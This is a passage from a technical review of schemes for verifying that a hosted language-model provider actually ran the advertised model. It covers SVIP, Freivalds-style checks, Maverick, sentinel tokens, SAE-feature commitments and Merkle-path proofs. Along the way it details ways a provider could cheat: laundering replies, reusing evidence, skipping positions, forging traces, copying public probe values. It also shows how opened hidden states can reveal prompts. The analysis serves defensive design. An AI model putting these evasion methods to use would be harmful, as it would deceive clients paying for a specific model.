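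Providers normally process many requests together and read the weights once for the whole batch, which reduces the advantage. The table uses the same assumptions and shows, for different numbers of simultaneous requests, the time per request as a share of the time honest service takes.

| Method | Operations | 1 request | 32 requests | 256 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M throughout (honest) | 140 trillion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
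| M processes the prompt, M′ writes | 84 trillion | 11% | 28% | 60% |
| M′ writes, M processes everything | 154 trillion | 11% | 47% | 110% |
| M′ alone | 14 trillion | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At 256 requests the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, and the times match the operation counts. Laundering stops being worthwhile at about 117 simultaneous requests. The true figure is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out the stored values for earlier tokens. M must also read these values at every step, and requests can share them only if they begin with the same text.

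Liu measured a cheat of this kind and found much less to gain. With Qwen3-1.7B as M, 200 prompts and 96-token replies on one RTX 3090, serving M′ and taking the evidence from M took 97.0% as long as honest service. Liu's usual substitute for this model is Qwen3-0.6B. If the timing test used it too, the operation count would predict about 135%, so the measured time was well below that prediction. Liu presents the figure as a single operating point, and it doesn't show that the saving would also be small for a 70B model. The two Qwen models have the same number of layers, and in models this small the fixed time for starting each layer's work probably outweighs the time for reading weights.

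The computation that laundering requires also depends on which layer the evidence comes from. SVIP uses the last layer, so the provider has to run all of M. Liu's protocol uses a layer about 46% of the way through Gemma-2-2B. Later layers don't affect earlier ones, so a provider could stop M at that point. In the 70B example, laundering would then take about 78 trillion operations, 44% less than honest service, even on fully loaded hardware.

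This weakens Song's economic argument that recomputing a valid trace afterwards costs at least as much as honest inference. Recomputing takes at least as many operations but often less time, and providers pay for time on their hardware. But laundering works only if nobody checks whether M would have chosen the tokens, and Song's design does check them against M's sampling rule.

Such a check takes the verifier little computation, for the same reason that laundering takes the provider little. *TOPLOC* (2025) records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which another provider can check with a fraction of the original computation. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the verifier processes the prompt and reply in one prefill pass, draws a token at each position with the recorded random seed, and counts how often it differs from the token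 in the reply. *VeriLLM* (2025) explicitly describes laundering and counters it in a similar way. Its verifiers recompute M's last-layer hidden states, derive the next token from them, and compare it with the one the provider sent. The paper claims that mismatches will appear at several checked positions "with overwhelming probability" unless M′ happened to write exactly what M would have.

That claim assumes that M has one correct reply to each prompt, which requires fixed sampling randomness, and that the check strictly limits mismatches. Song's default setting accepts a reply if fewer than half of its tokens break the sampling rule. A laundered reply therefore passes if M′ picks the token M would have picked at more than half of the positions, which a close relative of M might well do.

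Laundering differs from speculative sampling only in that the provider keeps the tokens M rejects. An honest provider replaces them with tokens from M and continues from there.

### Reusing old evidence

A provider can pass the check without running M for the current request by sending evidence saved from an earlier one. Sun and colleagues give the example of a user who trains a classifier to detect whether hidden states come from M. The classifier will accept any of M's hidden states, including ones the provider stored while processing somebody else's prompt, so the provider only has to run M′. SVIP prevents this by making the label depend on the prompt.

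However, SVIP doesn't stop a provider from reusing M's hidden states when a prompt repeats, because they don't depend on the secret. A provider can store them for a common prompt and compute a valid vector under each new secret with very little computation. The vector may also pass for a slightly reworded prompt, whose label would be similar, though Sun and colleagues didn't test this. Reuse reduces the provider's computation for such requests from 84 trillion operations to 14 trillion.

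Forbidding storage would be unreasonable because honest providers also store intermediate results for text that many requests share. This technique is called prefix caching, and Song lists it among the ordinary features of a production service.

A nonce forces new work by M only if it changes something M has to compute. If the provider only has to hash the nonce together with the evidence, it can hash stored evidence with the new nonce. Evidence that covers the reply is harder to reuse, because M′ generates a new text each time and M's hidden states for the old text don't match it. The provider can still reuse the evidence together with the old reply, unless the nonce affects the reply itself, for instance by setting the random seed for sampling.

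### What a scheme has to require

The provider must be bound to evidence for every reply, including the many that nobody will check. Otherwise it can run M for the checked replies alone, and its computation falls back towards 14 trillion operations. The overhead can be small. In Liu's protocol, the evidence is 224 bytes per request, and the verifier inspects only a sample.

The evidence must also depend on the tokens of the reply. *VeriLLM* uses signatures and Merkle trees to join the tokens and hidden states in one ordered record, so that a provider can't attach hidden states for one text to another. In the running example, this raises the computation needed to cheat from 84 to 154 trillion operations. Since laundering can still save time, the verifier must also check the choice of tokens.

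Finally, the provider must commit to its evidence before it knows what the verifier will inspect. If it knew that a reply would not be inspected, it could skip M and commit to arbitrary numbers. Knowing that the last position of a reply will be inspected helps it much less, because a hidden state depends on all earlier tokens, so the provider still has to run M over everything before that position.

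## Checks the provider cannot tell from ordinary work

A provider that never learns which part of its work the client checks has to do all of it properly. Auditors who pose as users rely on this. The schemes below go further by hiding a check inside the computation of each reply, using a secret vector or encryption.

### A secret test for a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying a weight matrix W by a vector x. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check matrix products without recomputing them. The client picks a secret random vector r and computes rᵀW in advance. When the provider returns y as the value of Wx, the client compares (rᵀW)x with rᵀy. The two numbers are equal if y is correct.

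Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}5\\6\end{pmatrix},\quad y=\begin{pmatrix}17\\39\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

In advance, the client computes rᵀW = (2·1 + 3·3, 2·2 + 3·4) = (11, 16). Then

$$(r^\top W)x = 11\cdot 5 + 16\cdot 6 = 151, \qquad r^\top y = 2\cdot 17 + 3\cdot 39 = 151$$

If the provider returns (17, 40) instead, the right-hand side is 154 and the check fails. But the wrong answer (20, 37) passes, because it also gives 151. It differs from the true answer by d = (3, −2), and the check misses an error exactly when r·d = 0. Here 2·3 − 3·2 = 0. Somebody who knows r can construct such an error, but without r they could only find one by luck.

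To make that luck precise, the client works modulo a prime p, so that all numbers lie between 0 and p − 1 (a *finite field*). Suppose the error d is nonzero in its k-th entry. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one of the p possible values of its k-th entry makes r·d zero. A wrong answer therefore passes one check with probability 1/p, which is about one in two billion for the prime 2,013,265,921. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the same argument for vectors r that contain only zeros and ones, where the probability is at most one half, so the client has to repeat the check.

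For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, the product takes 67 million multiplications and the check about 16,000. But *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) points out that computing rᵀW takes as many multiplications as computing Wx. The client saves work only if it computes rᵀW once and reuses it, so r must stay secret across many requests. *Maverick* objects that a reused secret leaks, as it does in Slalom, an earlier system. The leak is slow if the prime p is large. A provider that sends k wrong answers and learns whether each one passed has at most a k/p chance of getting one through, which for a million attempts is about 1 in 2,000. Once one passes, though, the provider can add the same error to later answers. The client can prevent repeated attempts by leaving after the first failed check.

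Merbaum and colleagues avoid the stored secret by drawing a fresh one for each check. A vector r with only a few nonzero entries makes rᵀW quick to compute, but it would usually miss an error in a single entry of y. They therefore apply an error-correcting code, which turns any error in y into one that affects at least half the entries of a longer vector. A check of 31 random entries then misses all the affected ones with probability at most 2⁻³¹, and the client runs the check twice. The check requires a table that anyone can prepare and verify, because it depends only on the public weights and the code. The drawback is storage, since the table in their test on single matrices has eight times as many entries as the matrix.

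These bounds assume that the provider fixed its answer before it could learn the challenge. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) states this condition explicitly and also requires the client to use the same product it checked. Whoever prepares the check also needs W. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that an auditor who has only a commitment to secret weights can't compute rᵀW from it.

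### From one product to a whole model

Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so honest answers differ slightly from the exact product and the client has to allow for this. If the client tolerates a difference of 0.5 in the example above, (17, 39.1) gives 151.3 and passes. The bound of 1/p no longer applies, because small enough errors pass whatever r is.

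The other difficulty is that a model also applies normalisation, attention and activation functions between matrix products. These are not linear, so the client can't work out the projected output of such a step from its projected input. If the client checked only the products, a provider could multiply correctly but start from the wrong x.

*CommitLLM*, by the software company LambdaClass and researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, deals with both difficulties for models with 8-bit integer weights. The verifier keeps secret vectors for eight kinds of matrix and checks their products exactly. It recomputes the smaller steps, but can reproduce attention only approximately, because the provider's graphics card computes it in floating point, so the guarantee for attention depends on a measured tolerance. With more than 1,000 tokens of context, the recomputed attention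 values differed from the provider's by at most 8 units on an 8-bit scale for Qwen2.5-7B and 9 for Llama-3.1-8B, and more than 99.8% were within one unit.

LambdaClass reports that recording the values slows generation by 12–14%. For Llama 70B, checking one token across ten layers takes the verifier about 1.3 milliseconds without a graphics card. With one r for each kind of matrix, the verifier stores precomputed vectors containing about 6 million numbers for all 80 layers, or 25 MB at 32 bits each, compared with 140 GB for the weights.

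In *Maverick*, the provider runs the model and sends the client the result of every matrix product, 257 per token for Qwen3-32B. The client performs all the non-linear steps itself, using these results to derive the next input x. To check the products quickly, it adds up many claims about the same matrix, each multiplied by a secret random number, and checks only the sum. A false claim goes undetected with probability 1/p, or about 2⁻⁶² if the client uses two separate sums.

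For this to work, a laptop and a data-centre graphics card must produce results that are identical to the last bit. Merbaum and colleagues build every non-linear step from a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and square roots, which standard hardware rounds identically. They also round weights and inputs to integers small enough that no sum exceeds the prime. An honest provider must therefore serve this rounded version of M. It predicts text almost as well as the original, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, changing by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4. The client accepts only the highest-scoring token at each position, so the protocol as described doesn't cover random sampling.

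The provider does almost no extra arithmetic, but for Qwen3-32B it has to send 13.8 MB of results per token, or about 6.9 GB for a 500-token reply.

### Planting known answers in private inference

*Private inference* lets a provider run a model without seeing the prompt. In *fully homomorphic encryption*, the provider computes directly on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result. In *secure multi-party computation*, the client splits each number between servers. For example, to multiply a hidden 5 by 3, the client sends 12 to one server and −7 to another. The servers return 36 and −21, which add to 15. Real systems draw the shares at random from a finite range, so neither share reveals anything on its own. Matrix products work the same way, but non-linear steps require the servers to exchange messages.

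Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, use this privacy to hide a test. Their first protocol has four steps:

1. A trusted party runs M on many random three-token sequences and publishes the *logits*, the scores M gives every possible next token.
2. The client picks one sequence and inserts its three "sentinel" tokens at random positions in the prompt. An attention mask, which controls which tokens can influence which others, separates them from the real prompt.
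3. The provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt and mask and returns logits for every position.
4. The client decrypts them and compares those of the sentinels with the published ones.

The same run produces both the reply and the evidence, so to serve the substitute model M′ and still pass, the provider would have to treat the sentinels differently from the other tokens. Guessing their positions in a 500-token prompt succeeds about once in 21 million attempts.

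The comparison itself is strict. Pal and colleagues summed the absolute differences between logits for models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the largest total they found for honest runs and the smallest for each substitute.

| What the provider ran | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| M, with different batch sizes | 4.08 | 10.91 |
| M after one further training step | 471 | 1,090 |
| M with slightly simplified weight matrices | 833 | 7,223 |
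| M at 8 bits | 3,499 | 8,746 |
| Another model of the same family | 329,096 | 643,719 |

The recommended threshold is 15 to 20, which catches even the 8-bit copy that SVIP's tests left out. But the figures for honest providers come from ordinary runs on graphics cards. Many private-inference systems replace non-linear functions with approximations, so a real deployment would need to measure its own threshold, using published logits that allow for the approximation.

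Pal and colleagues identify a serious weakness they call the subsetting attack. Multi-party computation hides the contents of the tokens but leaves the positions separate, so the provider can skip some. If it skips one random position in a 500-token prompt with three sentinels added, it misses all the sentinels with probability 500/503, or 99.4%. If it skips a tenth of the positions, it still passes about 73% of the time. The client checks every forward pass, so a provider that skips this much throughout a long reply will almost certainly fail, but one that does it only occasionally may pass. Pal and colleagues advise against using the protocol alone with multi-party computation systems of this kind.

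A worse attack seems possible, and their security analysis does not consider it. Encryption hides the sentinels from the provider, but the provider can still compute with them and with the encrypted mask that marks their positions. It could write a program that uses the mask to extract the three sentinels, runs M on them and a smaller model from the same family on the rest, and puts the results back in order, all without learning where the sentinels were. M would then process 3 tokens instead of 503. A single provider could do this under homomorphic encryption. Under multi-party computation, all the servers would have to run the altered program, but they wouldn't need to pool their shares.

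### Noise on every token

The second protocol by Pal and colleagues is meant to prevent skipping. The client mixes one of 100 secret noise values into each real token before sending the prompt. The provider returns the last layer's hidden states, and the client uses a small trained network to identify the noise in each of them. The client accepts the response if the network identifies every value correctly and the sentinels also match. A provider that skips a position has at most a 1 in 100 chance of supplying the right noise there.

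On Llama-3.2-1B, the network recognised about 99% of the noise values, and the noise didn't make the model worse at predicting text. But 99% is too low for a rule that allows no mistakes. By Pal and colleagues' own formula, an honest provider passes with probability

$$0.99^{128} \approx 28\%$$

for a 128-token prompt, and 0.7% for 500 tokens. If the network's mistakes tend to occur together, the rate would be better. The client could also tolerate a dozen mistakes in 500 tokens, which would make false alarms rare and let the provider skip only a few positions. Pal and colleagues say that neither error rate is perfect, but they don't test such a rule.

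They got the best results by using the same noise value for every token in a sequence. This probably affects security, although they maintain that it doesn't. If all the real tokens carry the same noise, the provider can skip a position and return a copy of the hidden state from another one. The copy contains the right noise, so the provider again needs only the sentinels to survive. Separate noise for each token would prevent this.

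Both protocols add only three tokens per forward pass to private inference, but private inference is itself slow. Pal and colleagues timed Llama-2-7B on SIGMA, a two-server system, with a 128-token prompt and three sentinels. Generating one new token took 22 seconds, and generating 100 took 38 minutes. The cryptographic prover zkLLM needed 370 seconds and almost ten hours for the same outputs. The planted checks are about 15 times faster than zkLLM but still far too slow for a chat service. Trusted hardware could hide the prompt with a typical slowdown of only 5–10%, but the client would again depend on the chip maker to keep the sentinels secret.

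The two servers must also belong to operators that don't collude. If the operators pool their shares, they can read the prompt and find the sentinels. A single company that runs both servers could do this at any time.

### Outsourcing to two servers

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) also uses two servers that must not collude, but the client checks the results directly instead of relying on planted tokens. Even if the servers deviate from the protocol in any way, neither learns the client's query, and the client can verify the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights.

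Like *Maverick*, the protocol delegates matrix-vector products, and the servers do no more work than ordinary inference requires. Gupta and colleagues report that the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, which has no verification. If that ratio held for the case Pal and colleagues timed, a token would take about two seconds. For Llama-2-70B, the client stores 179 MB instead of the model's 140 GB.

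Merbaum and colleagues object that whoever prepares the published information must not collude with the server that does the computation. That assumption is reasonable when a developer publishes a model and unrelated companies host it. It fails when the developer hosts the model itself, or when a host prepares the information because the developer hasn't. The check requires the client to store far less than *Maverick* does, but its guarantee is computational, so a provider with enough computing power could forge a result. The bound in *Maverick* holds against unlimited computing power.

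| Scheme | What the client holds | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| LambdaClass | Secret vectors and their products with the weights | Whoever prepares the vectors, if not the client |
| Merbaum and colleagues | Public tables that depend on the weights | Nobody, if it checks the tables |
| Pal and colleagues, sentinels | Published logits for the sentinels | Whoever computed the logits; operators not to collude |
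| Pal and colleagues, noise | Also M's input and output tables and two small networks | Also whoever trained the networks |
| Gupta and colleagues | 179 MB for Llama-2-70B | Whoever prepares the check; operators not to collude |

### Proved and measured error rates

SVIP also withholds a secret from the provider, but Sun and colleagues measured its error rates on particular substitutes, and a better imitation can produce higher ones. Freivalds' bound covers every wrong answer because the proof doesn't depend on how the provider chose its error.

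The schemes also expose their secrets to different degrees. SVIP gives the provider a disguised form of the secret. In Freivalds' check, nothing the provider needs for its work depends on the secret r, so the provider can learn about r only from the client's verdicts.

The evidence for the sentinel protocol is part calculation and part measurement. Pal and colleagues can calculate the chance of guessing three hidden positions, assuming that the encryption is secure. Their evidence that only M produces the right logits comes from measurements on small models, with substitutes they chose themselves.

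SVIP's looser guarantee makes it much easier to deploy. The provider can keep its usual floating-point software and sends a few kilobytes per request, compared with megabytes per token for *Maverick*.

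## Committing to the computation before the challenge

A verifier doesn't need to keep its check secret if the provider has to commit to its evidence before the verifier decides what to check. In the running example, the provider sends the root of a Merkle tree over the trace together with the 500-token reply. The verifier then picks random positions in the trace for the provider to open.

Committing before the challenge keeps the provider from changing the values once it knows the positions, but it doesn't prove where the values came from. A provider can build a valid tree from random numbers or from the hidden states of M′ and open every position correctly. It can also commit to a laundered trace, which comes from M even though M′ generated the reply.

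So the verifier has to test the values it opens. It can compare them with reference values from M, as Ziyang Liu proposed in April 2026 in *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*. Or it can use M's weights to check whether the values are consistent with each other, as Pranay Anchuri and colleagues proposed in March 2026 in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

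### Thirty-two features per token

Liu takes the evidence from one layer near the middle of the model. The provider passes each token's hidden state through a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network separately trained to rewrite hidden states as much longer lists of numbers, called features. Nearly all the features are zero for any token, and the network can approximately rebuild the hidden state from the nonzero ones. Single features often respond to something recognisable in the text, such as a topic or a grammatical role. For Gemma-2-9B, the autoencoder turns 3,584 numbers into 131,072 features, of which about 114 are active on average. For Qwen3-1.7B, Liu uses a close relative called a transcoder.

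The provider keeps the 32 strongest features of each token and their values, rounded to 16 bits. It hashes them into a leaf together with the token's position, the name of the model, a nonce, and hashes of the prompt and reply. The verifier opens a few random leaves and scores each one against a public library of 96 *probes*. A probe consists of a short prompt, the 32 features that M activates most strongly on it, their average values μ, and the spread σ of each value across honest runs. The score of token t against probe i is

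$$z_i(t) = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{|\hat f_{t,j} - \mu_{i,j}|}{\sigma_{i,j}}$$

where $S_i$ is the probe's set of features and $\hat f_{t,j}$ is the value that the provider committed to, or zero if feature j is not among its 32. Suppose a probe has a reference value of 10 and a spread of 0.5. A committed value of 10.4 adds 0.8 to the sum, while a missing feature adds 20. The verifier averages the scores over the probes and rejects the reply if the average z exceeds a threshold.

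The provider's extra work is small. On one Nvidia L4 card, encoding and committing added 18.5% to the time of a forward pass for a single request, and at most 2.1% when the card processed 32 requests together. Liu puts the evidence at 224 bytes per request, but that covers only the root and one opened token. The neighbouring hashes add 320 bytes per opening for a text of 1,000 tokens, so the total for one opening is still small, at 544 bytes.

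### How close the substitutes came

Liu sets the threshold at the highest score among honest runs. For Qwen3-1.7B, the first 64 runs gave a threshold of 1.13. Liu then made 48 more honest runs with different random seeds, half of them with a different program for computing attention, and the first threshold would have rejected 24 of the 48. The change of seeds mattered far more than the change of program. Liu raised the threshold to 1.509, the maximum of all 112 runs, and calculates with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 2.6%. This assumes 112 independent observations, but scores from the four positions in one run have a correlation of 0.88. Counting each group of four as one observation leaves 28 observations and raises the limit to about 10%.

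The protocol rejected all 17 substitutes in the main comparison. The substitutes' hidden states usually have a different length from M's, so the simulated provider converts them with a linear map. In the stronger attacks, the provider also fine-tunes M′ to imitate M's hidden states, using LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table gives the scores.

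| Advertised model | Threshold | Substitutes with a linear map | Best fine-tuned substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.51 | 52.4 to 81.3 | 4.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.09 | 205.6 | 105.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.09 | 280.2 to 283.3 | 43.7 |

The closest attack, on Qwen3-1.7B, reached 2.78 times the threshold after 24 minutes of training on one rented GPU, at a cost of about $0.32. Longer training with more trainable weights reached 6.42 times the threshold. An attacker with access to the scoring rule reached 4.99, 6.89 and 7.80 times in three runs that differed only in their random seed. Because results vary this much, a provider could repeat a cheap attack a few hundred times and keep the best result. Liu leaves longer training and full fine-tuning for later work. For the fine-tuned attackers, the margin shrank from 97 times the threshold on Gemma-2-2B to 40 times on Gemma-2-9B, although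 the larger model's autoencoder has eight times as many features. This contradicts Liu's claim that the margin grows with the number of features.

On both Gemma models, fine-tuning the substitute to imitate M's features ruined its ability to predict text, which Liu counts against the attack. But the provider can write replies with the original M′ and run the fine-tuned copy over the finished text only to produce evidence. In the 70B/7B example, the two runs take 28 trillion operations, compared with 140 trillion for serving M honestly.

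Parallel serving with M itself still passes every check, and it took 97% of the honest running time in Liu's test. Liu suggests combining the protocol with trusted hardware to prevent this.

### Which text the scores come from

The protocol also has to stop a provider that runs no model at all and simply invents 32 features to match the public library. The library has 96 × 32 = 3,072 entries, but many probes share features, so it contains only U = 1,472 different ones. A token can carry k = 32 of them. Liu concludes that no invented set can score below

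$$z \ge \left(1-\frac{k}{U}\right)c = \left(1-\frac{32}{1472}\right)\cdot 22.78 \approx 22.3$$

where c is the median penalty for a missing feature. This argument doesn't hold in general. It assumes that a forger picks features of average usefulness, though one feature occurs in 66 of the 96 probes, and it treats the median penalty as a minimum. Liu also calculates the best possible forgery exactly, which avoids both problems. The lowest score that any 32 features can reach against the whole library is 44.24, or 29 times the threshold.

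That calculation holds regardless of where the 32 features came from. Even if M itself computed them for a token in a customer's text, they would match only a small part of the library, and the score would be at least 44.24. But no honest run scored above 1.509, and the best fine-tuned substitute scored 4.19, so these scores can't come from comparing one token's features with all 96 probes.

The scores make sense if Liu ran the model on each probe's own prompt and compared the result with that probe's reference values. Each probe then has its own set of 32 features, and an honest run should differ from the reference only by numerical noise, as the scores appear to. The appendices list the number formats, attention programs, positions and seeds used for the honest runs, but not the input text. Liu does define the reference values as M's features on the probe prompt and describes the pool of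 honest runs as synthetic.

If this reading is right, the experiments don't test the protocol that Liu describes. An honest provider would fail practically every check on ordinary traffic, where the text is not a probe prompt. The verifier could send the 96 probe prompts as requests instead, but the library is public, so a provider could recognise them and run M on those alone. It could even avoid running M by copying each probe prompt's 32 reference values from the library and committing to them. Rounding to 16 bits changes a value by at most 0.4%, and the average reference value is 57 times its spread, so the copied features would score at most about 0.2, which is better than most honest runs. The calculated minimum of 44.24 doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one set of features scored against every probe.

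Liu proposes changing the probes regularly or keeping some secret. Secret reference values would prevent copying, but the provider could still look for requests that resemble probes. Dropping the library would be more reliable. A verifier with M's weights, which TOPLOC also requires, could run the actual prompt and reply through M up to the chosen layer, compute the features and compare them with the opened ones. This would take about half a prefill pass. Liu's measurements suggest this could work, since features from M and from the tested substitutes differ clearly on the same text.

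### Random paths through the whole trace

Anchuri and colleagues need no reference values. Somebody the verifier trusts commits to M's weights once, after training. The provider then commits to the intermediate values of each run, and the verifier follows a chain of calculations from the output back to the prompt:

1. The provider runs M and sends the output with the root of a Merkle tree over the trace.
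2. The verifier sends a random value that selects a path. The path starts at one number in the output, continues to one of the numbers that M used to calculate it, and so on through every layer.
3. The provider opens each number on the path, all the numbers that feed into it, and the weights that connect them.
4. The verifier recalculates each number on the path and accepts if all of them are right:

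$$\tilde a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\,\tilde a_i\Big)$$

Here $\tilde a_j$ is a number that the provider committed to, $w_{ij}$ are M's weights, and φ is the layer's non-linear function.

Suppose a model has inputs 5 and 6. Its first layer calculates 1·5 + 2·6 = 17 and 3·5 + 4·6 = 39, and its output is their sum, 56. A provider that wants to claim 57 can commit to 17 and 40. The verifier first checks the output, which passes because 17 + 40 = 57. It then picks one of the two committed numbers at random and checks it against the inputs. This check fails only if the verifier picks the second number, which should be 39.

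The cheat therefore succeeds half the time here, and wider layers make it easier. If a layer has N numbers and the provider falsifies one of them, checking a single path detects it with probability 1/N, or about 0.02% for the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama-2-7B's hidden states. This weakness is more useful for tampering with an answer than for saving money, because the provider still has to run M to keep the rest of the trace consistent with M's weights.

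Anchuri and colleagues check a path through the trace that crosses every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change. They first considered checking numbers scattered at random across the trace, but rejected this because traces from different models tend to diverge only in the later layers, so checks in early layers would often miss a substitution.

The method is very fast. For Llama-2-7B with a 64-token text on one RTX 3090, it compares with zkLLM as follows:

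| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's time for the evidence | 5.8 ms to commit | 388 s to prove |
| Size of the evidence | about 3.4 MB | 183 kB |
| Verifier's time | 12 ms | 2.4 s |

The provider is about 67,000 times faster than with zkLLM, but zkLLM gives a different guarantee because it proves every step of the calculation. The provider also has to keep the trace until the challenge arrives. Anchuri and colleagues commit to six tables of numbers per layer, which would take up about 8 GB for 1,000 tokens on a 70B model at 16 bits per number. A busy provider would therefore need to receive challenges soon after each answer or have a way to recompute the trace exactly.

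### What the path test guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues call their main guarantee *other-model soundness*. It covers a provider that runs M′ and commits to the real trace of M′. For a prompt q, the guarantee bounds the probability of an undetected substitution:

$$\Pr\big[\Delta(M(q),M'(q))>\delta \text{ and the test accepts}\big] \le \varepsilon_{\text{sep}}+\varepsilon_{\text{test}}$$

Δ measures how far apart the two models' outputs are. The first error term is the probability that the outputs differ by more than δ although the traces are similar. The second is the probability that the path misses a difference between the traces. No theorem gives either probability for language models, so both have to come from experiments.

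The guarantee applies only if the outputs differ by more than δ. Anchuri and colleagues say it extends to quantized and distilled copies of M that produce sufficiently different outputs on typical prompts. A good 8-bit copy's outputs may be too close to M's for the guarantee to apply. They didn't test quantized models, and they warn that a provider could exploit rounding errors in low-precision formats.

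Their language-model experiment compares the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base version it was trained from. The two models' weights differ by about 5%. On 25 texts, the average difference between their traces grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. A similar test on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, found differences on all 176,100 paths. These results show that the method can distinguish closely related models of the same size. But a provider gains nothing by replacing a 7B model with another 7B model. A smaller M′ has a trace of a different shape, so the provider would have to forge a trace that fits M.

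### Three attempts at forgery

Anchuri and colleagues tried three ways of forging a trace:

- **Gradient descent.** The attacker adjusts the input step by step until the network produces the desired output, then uses the resulting intermediate values. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the forged traces stayed at least 0.373 away from M's true values across about 3.5 million paths.
- **Inversion.** The attacker starts from the output and calculates backwards through the layers. On a small three-layer network, none of the 120 forgeries came within 0.0001 of the true values in every layer, but 73% came within 0.1.
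- **Swapping.** The attacker takes M's real output, exchanges the scores of the most and least likely tokens, and adjusts values near the start of the model to match. On Llama-2-7B-chat, this came much closer than gradient descent, with a smallest distance of 0.031.

All these distances measure how far the forged trace is from M's true trace. The verifier doesn't have the true trace, so it checks whether the committed values fit each other. In the example with inputs 5 and 6, if the provider secretly runs M on 6 and 6, the middle numbers become 18 and 42 and the output becomes 60. All three are wrong, but the output passes its check because 18 + 42 = 60. The verifier catches the forgery only when it compares the inputs with the real prompt.

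The swap attack has the same structure. M calculates everything after the altered values, so the verifier's checks on those layers would mostly pass, however far the forged trace is from the true one. The forgery can fail only where the altered values enter and where the swapped scores replace M's scores. A distance of 0.031 therefore doesn't show that the verifier would reject the forgery. A better experiment would apply the verifier's check to the forged traces, and a better attack would try to minimise the errors that this check detects.

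Attention creates a further difficulty because the values for one token depend on all the tokens before it. The swap attack alters only the last token's values, so a path that crosses to an earlier token may reach the prompt without including a false value. If the path must stay with the last token, nobody checks the earlier tokens' values, though the last token's result depends on them. The evidence appears to omit these dependencies, since the opened values take up 3.14 MB before compression, which is exactly one token's 4,096 numbers at 32 bits from each of the 192 tables. Checking attention would require values from the other tokens too.

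Even a perfect path test would not check how the words were chosen. Anchuri and colleagues define a language model's output as its next-token probabilities, so a laundered reply passes on every path unless the verifier also checks its tokens against those probabilities.

### Letting a second server object

The same paper describes a variant for two servers that both claim to have run M but return different results. It finds the false claim with certainty as long as one server is honest. Each server commits to its trace in a fixed order, with each value accompanied by a running hash of everything before it. A referee asks both servers to open the value and hash at the midpoint. If both match, the traces first differ after the midpoint; otherwise, they first differ at or before it. The referee keeps halving the range until it finds the first value on which the servers differ, then recalculates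 that value from M's weights.

The 64-token trace above has about 50 million values, so the referee needs roughly 26 rounds. One falsified value is enough to expose the dishonest server, which removes the weakness of random paths. However, somebody has to pay a second server to run M on every disputed request. Both servers must also produce identical numbers, because otherwise rounding differences would make an honest server look dishonest.

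### Shorter openings from polynomials

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, change the commitment itself. They replace the hashes with polynomials, which allow shorter openings when each node of the tree has many branches. Suppose a provider wants to commit to the values 3, 5 and 9. The polynomial f(X) = X² − X + 3 takes these values at X = 1, 2 and 3. To open the second value, the provider divides:

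$$\frac{f(X)-5}{X-2} = X+1$$

The division leaves no remainder only because f(2) is 5, and a false value of 6 would leave one. The verifier checks the equation at one secret point that neither side knows. For example, at X = 10, f(10) − 5 = 88, which equals 11 × 8. A trusted party has to choose the point, publish it in encrypted form and delete the original, because anyone who knows it can forge openings.

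A model's values form a grid, with dimensions such as layer and token, so Baser and colleagues use polynomials in several variables. Finding a polynomial for 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with two. They arrange the commitments in what they call a Terkle tree and let the verifier focus on the layers that most affect the output. For Llama 2, they report that the provider's work adds 0.97% to inference time, the verifier's work adds 0.12%, and the verifier needs no graphics card.

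Their comparison with Merkle trees is less convincing because it uses trees with 64 branches per node, where opening one of 16.8 million values takes 252 neighbouring hashes. An ordinary Merkle tree, with two branches per node, needs 24 hashes (768 bytes) and doesn't require a trusted party.

A better commitment also doesn't make it any more likely that M produced the committed values. Baser and colleagues write that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance", even though the chance of opening a false value is negligible. The probability of catching a wrong output depends on which values the verifier asks for.

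### What an opened hidden state reveals

Opening part of a trace can disclose the prompt to the verifier. This is a problem if an outside auditor checks customers' conversations, but not if the verifier is the user who wrote the whole prompt. Baser and colleagues make this objection to TOPLOC, which exposes internal states to the verifier.

An auditor with M's weights can often work out the text by trial and error. A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so an auditor who knows the earlier tokens can run every possible next token through M and see which one gives the opened hidden state. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so one position takes at most 448 trillion operations, or about 0.2 seconds on the hardware assumed earlier. If the provider opened every position of a 500-token prompt, the auditor could recover the prompt in about two minutes.

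Opening a few random positions reveals less, but each hidden state still carries information about everything before it. An auditor who knows that a company uses a standard letter could learn the customer's name by inserting one name after another, running M, and comparing the result with the hidden state at any opened position after the name. A user acting as verifier could learn a provider's hidden system prompt in the same way.

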